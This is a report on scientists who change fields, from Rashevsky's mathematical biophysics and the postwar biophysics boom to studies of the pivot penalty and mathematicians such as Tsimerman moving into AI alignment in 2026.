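Rashevsky earned a doctorate in theoretical physics in Kiev in 1919, emigrated, and by the late 1920s was studying tiny suspended droplets for Westinghouse in Pittsburgh. Growing droplets can split in two, and according to one of his students, he asked a biologist at a party whether cells divided in the same way. The biologist replied that nobody knew or could know, because this was biology. *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics* (Abraham, 2004) repeats this story and traces what he did in response.

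Rashevsky's simplest model of a cell was a sphere of radius r. Food enters through the surface at a rate of 4πr²h(n₀ − n), where n₀ is the concentration of food outside, n is the concentration inside, and h measures how easily food gets in. The cell uses up food throughout its volume at a rate of (4/3)πr³qn, where q measures the speed of the reaction. When the two rates are equal, n = n₀/(1 + qr/3h), so a larger cell has a lower concentration of food inside. Rashevsky then added growth and surface tension, and looked for the size at which the cell would split.

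Rashevsky's comparison of a cell to a droplet was respectable, but his equations referred to no particular cell. The physiologist Ralph Lillie, who made the same comparison, put sea urchin eggs into diluted seawater and counted how many burst at different times. Rashevsky also proposed that a nerve fires when an exciting substance sufficiently outweighs an inhibiting one. In 1939 the physiologist Bernard Katz found little fundamental difference between this theory and A. V. Hill's, except that Hill had tested his predictions extensively.

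Biologists engaged with Rashevsky's work at first, inviting him to several Cold Spring Harbor meetings and asking how his theories applied to particular experiments. One physiologist pointed out that a constant in his equation for nerve impulses changed with the type of stimulus. In 1936, Rashevsky replied to such criticism that a theoretical science had a right to exist for its "internal logical consistency and beauty". He compared his work to theoretical physics, but Abraham notes that theoretical physicists also expect a theory to make predictions.

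Weaver asked other scientists for their opinions of Rashevsky's work. W. J. V. Osterhout of the Rockefeller Institute found frequent biological errors in it, but favoured encouraging Rashevsky if he worked with a competent biologist. The Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang noticed that when a calculation could continue in several ways, Rashevsky increasingly chose the one with the simplest mathematics.

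Rashevsky built his own group instead of finding such a partner. In 1939 he founded the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, which he edited and where he published many of his own papers. Within a few years he had written about cancer, the movement of snakes and the interaction of social classes. Alvin Weinberg, a former student, thought he covered too many subjects to test any of his models decisively.

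Mathematics itself was not the obstacle. R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright also began with unrealistic cases, such as very large populations that mate at random. But their equations predicted how the frequency of a gene would change, and other biologists could check those predictions in real populations.

Experimenters hardly used Rashevsky's models, which is better evidence that his science had failed than the cuts to his group. The group's last grant from the Rockefeller Foundation ended in 1952, and soon afterwards the university cut it from seven full-time members to three. But the university was short of money, and members of the group had come under suspicion of communism.

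His supporters valued the place he made for mathematical work more than any particular theory. The journal still exists, as the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*. Rashevsky may have had more influence on computing than on the study of cells. In 1943 the journal published Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's model of a network of simplified nerve cells, an ancestor of today's neural networks. *The Dawn of Mathematical Biology* (Hoffmann, 2018) calls Rashevsky's efforts vital to that model. In Web of Stories' *The influence of Nicholas Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky recalls finding Rashevsky's book by chance in a library and being strongly influenced by it.

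### The biophysics boom

After the war, American universities set up biophysics programmes, and the government provided much of the money. In *The Midcentury Biophysics Bubble*, Rasmussen (1997) likens this boom to a financial bubble and connects it with Hiroshima. The bomb had shown what physicists could do with a large budget, which made it easy to hope for similar achievements in biology and medicine. Other subjects attracted such hopes too, and the historian David Kaiser (2012) finds that many measures of postwar science follow the pattern of a speculative bubble.

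"Biophysics" was a label for many kinds of work that shared no central question. It could mean studying the structure of proteins, the electricity of nerves, the effects of radiation, or almost anything else a physicist could measure in a living thing. A new programme could therefore hire people and buy instruments before anyone had decided which questions to study.

Delbrück said that hundreds of physicists had told him they knew ultraviolet spectroscopy or X-ray diffraction and asked him for a biological problem to apply it to. He thought they should become biologists, find an interesting problem, and then learn whatever technique it needed. He also said that physics had contributed "immensely" to biology's methods, though not much to its concepts. These opinions are compatible, because a technique can be very useful to someone who already has a question.

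The Carnegie Institution in Washington did better than most. According to Carnegie Science, biologists' experiments took up about half the time on its newest particle accelerator in 1939. The institution also built a cyclotron, which began operating in 1944, to make radioactive tracers for them. When its physicists formed a biophysics section after the war, they already knew biologists who wanted their help. One of these physicists was Richard Roberts, who had taken Delbrück's phage course. His group used tracers to follow how bacteria build their components, and in 1958 he suggested the name "ribosome" for the particle that assembles proteins.

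Biophysics survived the boom, and the Biophysical Society, founded in the late 1950s, still exists. But the larger hope that biophysics would remake biology failed, as most of the prestige went to molecular biology instead.

### The biochemists' complaints

People were complaining about theorists in biology well before the boom. Edwin B. Wilson, himself trained as a mathematician, offered some "axioms" at the 1934 Cold Spring Harbor symposium, where Rashevsky also spoke. The first was that "science need not be mathematical", and the second was that mathematical work need not be scientific.

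Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University, described molecular biology as "the practice of biochemistry without a license". He had found that DNA contains equal amounts of the bases A and T, and of G and C, an essential clue to the double helix. When he met Watson and Crick in 1952, he was appalled by how little chemistry they knew. His criticism was fair, but he had known about the equal amounts for years without realising that the bases form pairs.

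Seymour Cohen, a phage researcher and former student of Chargaff's, objected in *Science* in 1975 that histories of molecular biology neglected biochemists. His own work supports him, because it revealed two facts that plaque counts could not have. In 1952 he and Gerard Wyatt found that some of Delbrück's standard phages have an unusual base in place of cytosine, and in 1957 he and Joel Flaks found that infected bacteria make a new enzyme needed to produce that base.

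Delbrück admitted that he had never learned biochemistry and might have been "glib and arrogant" about it. But he maintained that his doubts had been reasonable, because biochemists could show that a gene controls an enzyme without explaining how the gene makes the enzyme or copies itself. That description was fair in the 1940s but out of date by 1961, when Nirenberg used biochemical methods to start reading the genetic code.

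### Why some failures cost more than others

Gamow and Rashevsky both substituted elegance for evidence, but Gamow's mistake did much less harm. He sent his ideas to people who knew the data and enjoyed proving him wrong, and Brenner ruled out overlapping codes within about three years. Rashevsky had no such close partner, and he could continue his work for decades because his models rarely predicted anything an experimenter could check.

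Delbrück pursued his mistaken hope for longer than Gamow pursued his, but it did little harm because he pursued it through experiments. The one-step growth curve and the fluctuation test were useful whether or not heredity contained a paradox. The biophysics boom went wrong at an earlier stage, when funders paid for physicists and equipment before anyone had chosen a problem. More contact with experiment would not have fixed this, since many of these physicists were already experimenters. They needed a biological question, which the Carnegie physicists could get from biologists nearby.

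## What do large studies show about scientists who change field?

Most of what we know about the physicists in biology comes from a few dozen careers, many of them famous because they went well. Large databases of papers and grant applications also include lesser-known scientists. In these data, the further scientists move from their earlier work, the worse their papers tend to do, and it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topic even slightly. But the databases mostly record single papers by ordinary scientists, so they are a rough guide to what happens when a very good scientist changes field permanently.

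### Measuring how far a paper has moved

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measure how far each paper lies from its author's earlier work, using a number from 0 to 1 called pivot size. They count how often the new paper cites each journal, and how often the author's papers from the previous three years cited each one. Pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of these two lists of counts, so it is 0 if the lists have the same proportions and 1 if they have no journal in common.

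Suppose a mathematician's recent papers cited a number theory journal 3 times and an algebra journal 4 times. A new paper cites the algebra journal 3 times and a machine learning journal 4 times. With the journals in the order number theory, algebra, machine learning, the citation counts are (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0 + 12 + 0 = 12. Each list, treated as an arrow, has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The cosine similarity is 12/(5 × 5) = 0.48, so the pivot size is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. If the new paper cited only the machine learning journal, its pivot size would be 1.

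Hill and colleagues give three examples from 2020 papers on COVID-19. A researcher who had modelled urban crime wrote about forecasting the spread of the disease, a pivot of 0.95. Another, who had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza vaccines, wrote about a vaccine for the new virus, a pivot of 0.51. The third, who had worked on a related coronavirus in camels and on viruses in bats, wrote about isolating the new virus, a pivot of 0.18.

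### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 by pivot size and compared the two ends of the range. They call a paper a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. The pivot penalty, the fall in a paper's expected impact as pivot size rises, also appears in other measures of success and in a separate set of about a million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them.

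| Outcome | Lowest-pivot papers | Highest-pivot papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that became hits | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | About 30% above | About 55% below |
| Average rank by citations | 58th percentile | 36th percentile |
| Share of preprints published within five years | Almost all | About two-thirds |

The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 testable fields, and in most fields it has grown since 1970. When scientists move from one of 22 broad fields to another, their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. That increase is associated with a roughly 40% lower chance of writing a hit paper.

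High-pivot papers tend to cite pairs of journals that are rarely cited together, so they are original by the standards of science as a whole. But they cite fewer of the usual pairs, which may partly explain the penalty, since earlier research had found that hit papers typically add a few unusual combinations to a mostly conventional base. This can't be the whole explanation, because a large penalty remained when Hill and colleagues compared papers that were about equally conventional.

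### Comparing a researcher's own papers

Part of the penalty for changing direction may arise because weaker scientists do it more often, for example because their first line of work is going badly. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers by the same person. In one sample from 2005 to 2010, going from a pivot size of 0 to 1 lowered the chance of a hit by 7.5 percentage points when they compared papers by different people, and by 4.1 points when they compared each researcher's own papers. So differences between researchers explain a good part of the raw penalty, but more than half of it remains.

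Comparing only papers that the same researcher had published in the same journal shrank the penalty by another quarter, to 3.1 points. Newcomers may find it harder to get into widely read journals, but that explains only part of the penalty.

The evidence is mixed on whether the penalty grows with age, which matters to people who want to recruit senior scientists. Across all researchers, the penalty steepens by about 1.6% of its initial size with each year since a person's first publication. Hill and colleagues call this small, though if it continued steadily, the penalty would be about 50% larger after thirty years. But the pattern reversed when they compared each researcher's papers with one another and included only people who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. The penalty was then 5.0 points for those one to three years into their careers and 3.1 points for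 those ten or more years in, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures give little reason to think that older scientists are much worse at changing subject. The physicists who stayed in biology may have been young because young people were more willing to move.

### When events force a change

Scientists usually choose when to pivot, so something else in their lives might cause both the pivot and the weaker papers. Retractions partly avoid this problem because they give scientists who had been building on the retracted paper a reason to work on something else, even though those scientists did nothing wrong.

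Hill and colleagues identified about 18,500 scientists who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers at least twice before its retraction, excluding the retracted papers' own authors. They compared these scientists with others who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected scientists' average pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and the share of their papers that became hits fell by 0.7 percentage points.

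This supports the idea that pivoting itself does harm, but the fall is suspiciously large. If a full pivot leads to a fall of 4.1 points, a pivot of 0.037 should lead to a fall of about 0.15 points, but the observed fall was more than four times as large. Being forced to pivot may do more harm than choosing to. A retraction could also hurt scientists in other ways, for instance by destroying the basis of half-finished projects.

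A smaller study in the same paper makes the second explanation more likely. It followed 843 psychologists who had repeatedly cited findings that later failed to replicate. Their pivot size rose by only 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If the pivots caused all of that fall, a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by more than 100 points, which is impossible. The estimate is very uncertain, but the failed replications probably caused some of the fall directly.

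The COVID-19 pandemic drew scientists into research on the disease. Papers from 2020 had not had time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each by how often papers in its journal usually become highly cited. Among COVID-19 papers, too, those further from a scientist's earlier work did worse. The penalty persisted when they compared COVID-19 papers with other papers that the same people published that year.

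However, the penalty was less widespread for papers on COVID-19, appearing in 59.5% of fields compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. Some of the difference must be noise, because many fields had few papers on the disease. Still, we would expect this pattern if outsiders are penalized less in a subject where almost everybody is new, which would be good news for recruits to a young field.

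### Co-authors, teams and grants

Working with an expert, as Delbrück did with Ellis and Luria, may not spare a newcomer the penalty. Teams writing about COVID-19 had 1.5 more members than usual for their fields, an increase of 28%, and included unusually many people who had not worked together before. Papers by larger teams, and those with new co-authors, did better on average, but within each of these groups, papers with larger pivots still did worse. The same was true of papers with and without a grant, although large pivots seldom had one.

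A partner may still be useful. Hill and colleagues looked at whether a co-author was new to the researcher, and a new co-author may know no more about the subject than the researcher does. A partner like Luria, who already has the organisms and a good question, is much rarer than a new co-author.

### What the pivot studies leave out

Citations show how much other scientists used a paper, which is only a proxy for its value. Specialists may overlook good work by an outsider, and many people may cite a fashionable mistake. Hill and colleagues also tried measures that do not depend on citations by other scientists. They found that later patents are less likely to cite high-pivot papers, and that inventors' high-pivot patents are worth less, judging by how the owner's share price moved when the patent was issued.

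A bigger problem for this report is that Hill and colleagues score each paper separately. If a mathematician moves into AI alignment and stays, the first papers count as large pivots. After three years, though, the papers used for comparison are all about alignment, so later ones count as small pivots by an established author, and any success they have is credited to people who stay in their field. The penalty remained when Hill and colleagues used each author's whole career for comparison, but this doesn't show how a move turns out after ten years. They leave lasting moves to future work.

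The measure is also weaker for computer science, because its researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings and databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal. A computer scientist who publishes at the same conference every year can therefore seem to be changing field. Three of the ten fields with no penalty are parts of computer science, though its larger parts show the usual penalty.

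The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research papers, had one expert assess an earlier version of the paper. The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the method but thought the paper should have explored the benefits of pivoting further (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The reviewer also suggested the timing of rewards and changes in journal preferences as alternative explanations, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field.

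The published version answers two of these criticisms fairly well. The penalty looks similar whether citations are counted after two, five or ten years, so slow recognition can't explain it unless recognition takes more than a decade. The penalty also appears when the measure uses 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals. The criticism about benefits still stands, because a paper can be worth more to the field than its citations show. Gamow's proposed genetic code, for example, was wrong but prompted Crick and Brenner to work on the real one.

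### How much money does it take?

A switching cost is what a scientist gives up, or must be paid, to change research direction. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated it from how scientists applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic research in medicine. Scientists can usually propose any topic, but the NIH also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for a particular one. The American Council on Science and Health describes the resulting grants as typically lasting four years and worth $2–3 million.

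Myers looked at about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request that the scientist could have answered. On average, the chance that the scientist applied was about 1 in 1,800. To compare how strongly scientists responded to similarity and to money, he measured how similar each request was to the scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that gives a high score to two texts that often mention the same rare topics. Large sums also attract competitors, so he estimated how many each scientist should have expected and adjusted for that.

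Similarity affected whether scientists applied far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. Across Myers's checks, a typical difference in similarity (one standard deviation) changed the chance of applying three to nine times as much as a typical difference in the money on offer.

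His main result is that scientists would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. That is a small step. For a scientist who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is about the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and making a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. A 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year. The final abstract refers only to "a substantial amount of funding".

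The factor of four is a rough estimate, because it comes from comparing two responses and nobody observed scientists turning down three times the money and accepting four. NIH staff told Myers that they often use the requests to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. If NIH put more money behind unpopular topics, scientists would appear less interested in money than they are. Equipment also makes it harder for biomedical scientists to switch, since a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. A mathematician has little equipment to abandon, but would still give up years of specialised knowledge.

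It is less clear whether the money changed anyone's direction for long. Myers tracked grant winners' papers for five years after the award, and ACSH quotes an early draft in which he expected that lasting change would require much larger, sustained funding. He is more positive about targeted grants in the published paper. The scientists who pursued them appeared to be more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

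Security may matter as well as the amount of money. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on those without tenure. These are survey answers, so they show what people thought they would do, but they fit the case of Perutz, who was able to spend years on haemoglobin once he had a permanent unit.

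### What Fields medallists did next

A Fields medallist's situation is closer to that of a very strong recruit. The medal goes to mathematicians aged 40 or under and gives them enough prestige to work on whatever they like. In *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared the medallists with mathematicians who had won other major prizes but not this one. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the medal, after which the medallists published less.

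After winning the prize, Fields medallists became much more likely to write about subjects far from their prize-winning work, and Borjas and Doran attribute about half of the fall in the medallists' output to this. David Mumford, for example, won the medal in 1974 for algebraic geometry and later turned to computer vision.

Their result is evidence that even the best mathematicians lose something, mostly time, when they change subject, and that many will accept this loss voluntarily once they no longer have to prove themselves. The NIH data could not have shown the second point. But there are only a few dozen medallists, and many of their new subjects were other parts of mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman's move to AI safety in 2026 was a bigger change than most of theirs.

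### Outsiders after the death of a star

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied newcomers by following the fields they entered. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active and tracked the small subfields in which each had worked. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

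This finding can be consistent with the pivot penalty because the two studies make different comparisons. Hill and colleagues compare a paper with what its author might have written by staying in the same area. Azoulay and colleagues compare a subfield after its star's death with similar subfields whose star was still alive. A scientist could write a paper below their usual standard and still be a welcome addition to a subfield that had become too dependent on one person's ideas. As Myers points out, the study of deaths also relies on publications, so it misses people who tried to enter and never got anything published.

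The newcomers mostly came from neighbouring fields, and according to Azoulay and his colleagues they tended to stay away while the star was alive. A subject can therefore lose useful outsiders because they never try to enter it, even if it rejects none of them.

### Changing discipline before a doctorate

If the penalty came only from abandoning an established career, people who change subject before they have one should not face it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme.

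They measured the distance between subjects by how much the vocabulary of published abstracts differs. The distance from computer hardware to theoretical computer science is 0.07, from physics to astronomy 0.32, and from psychology to neuroscience 0.64. The average change of subject was 0.305. An applicant making a change of this size was 5.3% less likely to be admitted than similar applicants who stayed in their subject. Because the university admitted 15% of applicants, this is a difference of 0.8 percentage points, about the same as the effect of a grade average 0.06 lower on a four-point scale.

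Students who changed subject and enrolled took longer to graduate. At any given time, a student who had made a change of average size was 10.7% less likely to graduate than one who had not changed. Those who switched published about as much as other students, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the top fifth of their year. Xiang and colleagues can't say that changing subject caused the delay, since students who get bored easily may be more likely to switch.

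A recommender from the target field may help. An average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by about 1.1 percentage points among applicants without such a recommender and by about 0.3 points among those with one, roughly three-quarters less. This difference could easily be due to chance on the paper's preferred measure of distance, though it was statistically significant on both other measures. It's also unclear how a recommender would help. The letter might reassure the admissions committee, or applicants who know somebody in the field may already have learned more about it.

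### Predicting how exceptional recruits will do

A particular scientist can still do well after changing field, despite the average penalty. Suppose 20% of a mathematician's papers are hits, four times the normal rate, and changing field cuts this by the average 40%. The new rate is 12%, still more than twice the normal rate in the new field. This assumes that whatever made the mathematician exceptional carries over, which the studies can't establish.

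The data on papers don't support the idea that recruiters can accept a lower average in exchange for a better chance of something extraordinary. The tenth of papers with the smallest pivots are three to seven times as likely as the tenth with the largest to be among the most cited, at cutoffs ranging from the top 10% to the top 0.1%. But even the top 0.1% contains tens of thousands of papers, and people who hope to recruit a Delbrück want somebody who changes how a whole field works. Such changes are too rare to learn much about from statistics like these.

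The studies are more useful for setting expectations about the first few years. A recruit's first papers in the new field will probably be fewer and weaker than the ones that made their name, so a funder who judges the move by them may give up too soon. Money alone is unlikely to attract people whose interests lie elsewhere, as Yudkowsky's advisers told him about Tao. People whose work is already close to alignment should be much easier to persuade.

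Whether the move is worthwhile also depends on who would otherwise do the work. The pivot penalty compares newcomers' papers with those of people already established in a subject. In a large field such as cancer research, an outsider's paper may replace one by an expert, but in a field with perhaps a dozen full-time theorists, nobody else might work on the problem for several years.

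## Why have theorists moved into alignment, and why have others stayed away?

Scott Aaronson, Boaz Barak, Daniel Murfet and Jacob Tsimerman all held permanent university posts when they turned to alignment or AI safety. The first three moved before AI threatened anybody's career in mathematics. Tsimerman announced his move in July 2026. By then AI systems had begun to solve famous problems, and he expected them to overtake human mathematicians within two years. Many of his colleagues are also alarmed about the future of mathematics, but would rather defend the subject than leave it for AI safety.

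### Aaronson, Barak and Murfet

Aaronson studies what computers, especially quantum computers, can do efficiently at the University of Texas at Austin. After he publicly mentioned spending a year on alignment, OpenAI invited him to do it. In June 2022 he announced on his blog that he was taking a year's leave to find out what complexity theory could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want. "Yeah, I don't know the answer either," he added. He was drawn partly by how quickly researchers could now test new ideas. He kept his chair and worked mostly from Austin.

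Aaronson did not move into alignment because he was terrified of AI. Nine months into his job at OpenAI, he published a post called *Why am I not terrified of AI?* OpenAI did not have a well-defined problem ready for him either. In a 2025 talk, he recalled reporting his progress to Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, who really wanted to know how to define mathematically what it means for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson had no answer. He worked on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that people can tell where the text came from. He stayed for two years, then returned to Texas and started a small alignment theory group with philanthropic money.

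Barak, a Harvard professor known for his work on cryptography and complexity theory, moved more gradually. In 2019 he co-wrote a paper with Sutskever and others on how neural networks learn, which gave him a link to OpenAI well before he joined it in 2024. He had also been sceptical about the most dramatic risks. In November 2022 he and Benjamin Edelman, a doctoral student at Harvard, argued in an essay that AI would change the world but would not take it over by out-planning people.

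Barak's later writing suggests that he sees safety as a hard practical problem that people could neglect. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he argued that safety problems will not solve themselves as models improve. He also thought the aim should be "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity, which Sutskever had asked Aaronson to define. His work at OpenAI has been less theoretical than his earlier research. He has co-written papers on training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, and to admit when they have broken their instructions. He has also taught a course on AI safety at Harvard.

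Murfet gave up more than either of them, because he left a permanent post as a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. He was trained in algebraic geometry, which studies shapes defined by polynomial equations. These shapes can have sharp points and crossings, called singularities. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe had shown that singularities affect how some statistical models learn, including neural networks, and Murfet already knew the mathematics behind this theory from his training. In 2023 he and three researchers from outside the university proposed using the theory to study how structure forms inside a network during training. The four launched a nonprofit, Timaeus, and Murfet later left the university to direct its research. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues argued that developers align models largely by choosing their training data, without understanding well how the data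 shape what a model learns.

If a physicist gave something up to move into biology before anyone could know the move would work, that sacrifice was better evidence of motive than a later memoir. Murfet's resignation is the same kind of evidence. Aaronson and Barak risked less because they could return to their professorships.

### Tsimerman's announcement

On 23 July 2026, a few hours after he received his Fields Medal, Tsimerman was asked what he would do next. He said, "I'll be starting a position at OpenAI" (Cohen, 2026). He was 38, a professor at the University of Toronto, and had helped to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a decades-old prediction linking arithmetic and geometry. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* reports that, of the other three new medallists, one planned to go on studying differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI, and one had no idea.

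He was worried about AI before he took the job. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher he had known since maths camp, wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies and illustrates ways AI could kill all or almost all humans and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. In an interview with the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2026, before the medal, he said there was "a good chance" of extinction but gave no more precise estimate. He said he would support a total pause in AI development but doubted that it would happen.

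He was also losing confidence in mathematics as a career. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because a student starting a conventional project now might be preparing for a career that would no longer exist. He no longer knew how to advise mathematics students who had little interest in AI.

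Jacob Tsimerman had seen AI's progress at close range as one of nine mathematicians who checked OpenAI's disproof of a famous conjecture in May. According to Huxiu's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), a report from a Chinese business site, he had once tried the idea used in the disproof but given up because it would take too long. In a post on X that month, he explained that nearly everyone in his field, from professors to graduate students, works on special cases of one problem, the Zilber–Pink conjecture, or on strategies for attacking it. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as writing that his entire main research area would disappear if anyone proved the conjecture in general.

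Money may have made the choice easier. Huxiu reports pay of $500,000 to $1.5 million a year for senior scientists at leading AI companies, against $150,000 to $350,000 for tenured professors. But a new Fields medallist can expect generous offers from universities, and a mathematician who cared mainly about pay could have gone into finance much earlier. Tsimerman interned at the trading firm Jane Street as a graduate student and preferred the freedom of longer research projects. Some reports said he was leaving the university, but according to Cohen he is on leave, and the podcast TOE also calls his departure from academia temporary.

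Tsimerman told the *Toronto Star* that he chose a company because, for him, the best place to work on AI safety is inside a machine learning laboratory (Rieger, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). There is a good case for this view, since the companies have the newest models and decide how to train them. But they also profit from releasing those models, and an employee is less free than a professor to argue against releasing them.

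Tsimerman wants mathematicians to study how groups of AI agents behave and to prove that such systems will not act in unintended ways. According to Cohen, Tsimerman hopes to apply formal verification, which uses logic to prove that a system meets an exact specification. This is some distance from number theory, but he built his career on bringing expertise from one area to another. He told Quanta Magazine that doing so where nobody has used that expertise yet is "the golden goose".

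He began recruiting others before he started the job. The day after the announcement, he said he was using his publicity "to direct people into AI safety as much as I can" (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). He was compiling a list of resources for mathematicians who wanted to switch. The following week he welcomed an open letter in which employees of AI companies called for the United States to build the means to slow or pause AI development. He has been at OpenAI for only a few months, too short a time to judge his research there.

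Mathematicians and AI researchers criticised him, harshly according to the German science magazine Spektrum. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", meaning that OpenAI would waste his talent. A mathematics professor speaking off the record to Coda Story called it "a dick move". In Ultracold's *World's Best Mathematicians Discuss AI with Me*, a journalist who interviewed him for almost an hour found him candid and apparently altruistic, but pointed out that talk of danger also helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful.

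Ambrogioni's criticism is the easiest to assess. If Tsimerman is right about the next two years, AI would soon have proved the theorems he gives up, and little is wasted. If he is wrong, mathematics loses the work he would have done in some of his best years.

### What AI did to mathematics in 2026

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tsimerman helped to check the result. In July a mathematician at Anthropic, a student of Tsimerman's according to 量子位, used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI announced ten more major results on 1 August. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it released solutions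 to more than 700 other open problems.

After the September result, Aaronson wrote that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). He had moved into alignment four years earlier, so this expectation can't have been his reason for moving.

The mood was calmer in July, when the reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than twenty mathematicians at the congress where Tsimerman received his medal. The reporter was surprised by how many were optimistic about their own work. Yu Deng, another new medallist, expected AI to fill in technical details while people supplied the theories and ideas. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said early-career mathematicians were generally more anxious because they were less established.

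Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three early-career mathematicians at MIT, then surveyed this more anxious group in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. They sent an anonymous online form to colleagues at other universities, who passed it on through departmental mailing lists and group chats. The form was open from 17 September to 8 October and received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of the responses came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs.

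One question was whether respondents' chance of continuing in academic mathematics had gone up or down over the last couple of months. Of the 266 who answered, 69.9% (about 186 people) said it had gone down. But worried people were probably more likely to fill in the form, and someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. However, almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 solutions, so the mood may have worsened since.

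In written answers, some respondents described their fears. One had dropped at least two projects because AI might solve the problems first. Another imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Some objected to the work itself. One said they could compete by using AI as much as possible, but would not enjoy that kind of mathematics and might prefer to leave. Others were getting more done than before. One was happy to let AI advance the frontier, because "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

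Few of them mentioned moving into alignment. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the written answers and grouped three of these under personal career plans. The first respondent was considering a move into AI safety, but only if they became "sufficiently worried about existential AI risk" and believed it was possible to make a difference. The second was continuing with mathematics while preparing to leave if necessary, and the third wondered about studying something more applied.

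Mathematicians who leave academia have options besides alignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and start-ups including Harmonic and Axiom Math among their new employers. The number theorist Ken Ono left the University of Virginia for Axiom. He says in Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* that he receives a salary similar to his old one, plus shares. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ono told about 150 people at the University of California, Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed, and they reacted with anger and frustration.

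### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medal winners published a joint statement, which Tao posted on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao 2026). They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its open problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians value a famous problem largely because solving it usually requires new ideas, which other people then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. If a company rushes to announce a solution, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, mathematicians get the answer without much of the understanding. The signatories therefore consider the goals of the companies and those of mathematicians "severely misaligned".

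By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed. Deng was one of the original twenty-five signatories, less than two months after describing himself as an optimist. Tsimerman, who had publicly disagreed with parts of an earlier statement by mathematicians, was not among those twenty-five.

Both replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) are critical. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the objections will seem less convincing over time. He argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. He compares problem-solving to finding a ship's longitude, which once took great ingenuity and is now done by satellite. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees with the signatories that mathematics is about understanding.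 But he finds it naive to complain that large companies have commercial aims, and points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He wanted the medallists to propose changes to those rewards.

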